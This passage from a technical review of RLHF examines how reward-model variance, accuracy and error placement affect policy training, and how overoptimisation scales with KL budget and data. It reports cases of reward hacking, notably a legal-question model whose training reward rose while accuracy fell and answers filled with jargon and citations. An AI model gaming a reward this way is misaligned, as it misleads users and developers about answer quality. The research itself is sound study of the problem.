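| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first reward model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the second reverses B and C. But the variance is 0.00007 for the first and 0.20 for the second. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, true reward initially rises about 60 times as fast under the second.

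In this example the better reward model is the second, which also has the smaller uniform error, 0.1 compared with 0.49 for the first. Training can also be slow when $\hat r$ has no error, if the policy's usual responses really are about equally good. The linear regret bound of $2\varepsilon + s$ then has $\varepsilon = 0$, and all the regret comes from $s$, the shortfall that remains when training stops.

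Razin and colleagues also prove that the difference in speed can be arbitrarily large. For a policy with one adjustable score per response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement. Training can be fast with a reward model that misorders nearly every pair of responses, if that model scores one good response far above the rest.

They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B and treating the scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their ranking.

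| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models raised true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. An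 average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

With more training, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. High variance is therefore most useful for short training runs.

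The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy, since the model may separate one policy's typical responses well and another's poorly. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

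Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and it did not change the pattern in preliminary tests.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, extend this analysis to individual errors. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a much more common one 0.8 and all others −1. With the true reward, training first moves the policy towards the common response, where it can stall for a very long time. If $\hat r$ wrongly gives the common response −1, the policy moves straight towards the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough at the start.

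Other errors have little effect. A response that scores below the policy's average generally doesn't gain probability, so its exact score hardly matters. Errors on very rare responses also matter little at first, because a response's influence on the gradient is proportional to its probability.

This second result is compatible with the earlier example in which rare bad responses came to dominate the policy's output, because that example describes the end of training and developers usually stop sooner. In a version with only two responses and no KL penalty, a bad response that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. Shang and colleagues' limit on how common the affected responses can be also shrinks exponentially with training time. Stopping early can therefore protect a policy from a rare error that the Gibbs formula predicts will dominate.

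They used these results to define a *harm-aware* accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

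Another experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, with rewards that a program could check. When one constraint was initially much easier than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could teach it both.

### When more training makes the policy worse

The standard measurement of *overoptimisation* comes from a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, first released in 2022. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and tracked the fixed model's score as the policy moved away from its starting point. This score, which stood in for true reward, first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no similarly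 simple rule for its effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy may diverge from its starting point by at most $K$ nats, and developers have $M$ comparisons. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

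$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit applies because a policy within $K$ nats of the starting policy can't concentrate enough on the best responses to gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is typically no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

With $p = 1$, 3,000 comparisons limit the gain to 4.2 standard deviations, and 300,000 raise the limit only to 5.2. The data become the tighter limit when $K$ exceeds 8.7 nats with 3,000 comparisons and 13.3 nats with 300,000. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL budget near $\log(pM)$, because a larger budget risks overoptimisation without raising the limit on the gain.

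The experiments treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its preference labels. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward, both for best-of-$N$ selection and for reweighting responses by their scores. The theory assumes that each response's reward is independent of every other's, so a label gives no information about similar responses. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

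The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines for DPO and related methods at high KL divergences.

The decline can also begin very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model trained on legal questions for 476 steps. This table shows three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 questions kept out of training.

| Step | Reward in training | Accuracy | Logged KL |
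|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.0009 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.0020 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.0073 |

Eighty-four questions are too few to measure the early decline precisely, but the final result is clear. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

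The logged KL values are probably averages per token rather than divergences over whole answers. If 0.0073 nats were the divergence over whole answers, the total variation distance would be at most 0.06, and accuracy on the same questions could fall by no more than 6 percentage points. A per-token average of that size would add up to a much larger divergence over a long answer, so a developer who compared it directly with a KL budget for whole responses would badly underestimate how far the policy had moved.

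### Which parts of the theory do these results test?

The results support the theory's claim that the location of errors matters. Reward models trained on different prompts produced worse policies, and accuracy on relevant prompts predicted performance better than accuracy on general ones. But none of these benchmark studies measured a coverage coefficient, so they don't test the size of the effect that the bounds allow. The clinical-notes experiment comes closer to a controlled test of coverage because the researchers varied which responses they labelled.

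The experiments on reward variance test how quickly training approaches its optimum, a question that most of the regret bounds set aside.

The bounds for uniform error have hardly been tested, because nobody can measure the error on every possible response. Studies that treat one reward model as the ground truth could at least measure the mean squared error on the trained policy's responses, but their main comparisons use accuracy, variance or the amount of data.

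These studies also measure task scores or true reward without subtracting the KL penalty, so they cannot show whether regularised regret grows with the square of the error. The flat relationship between benchmark scores and policy quality does not contradict the bounds, because they set only an upper limit on the loss, and a poor reward model can still lead to a small loss.
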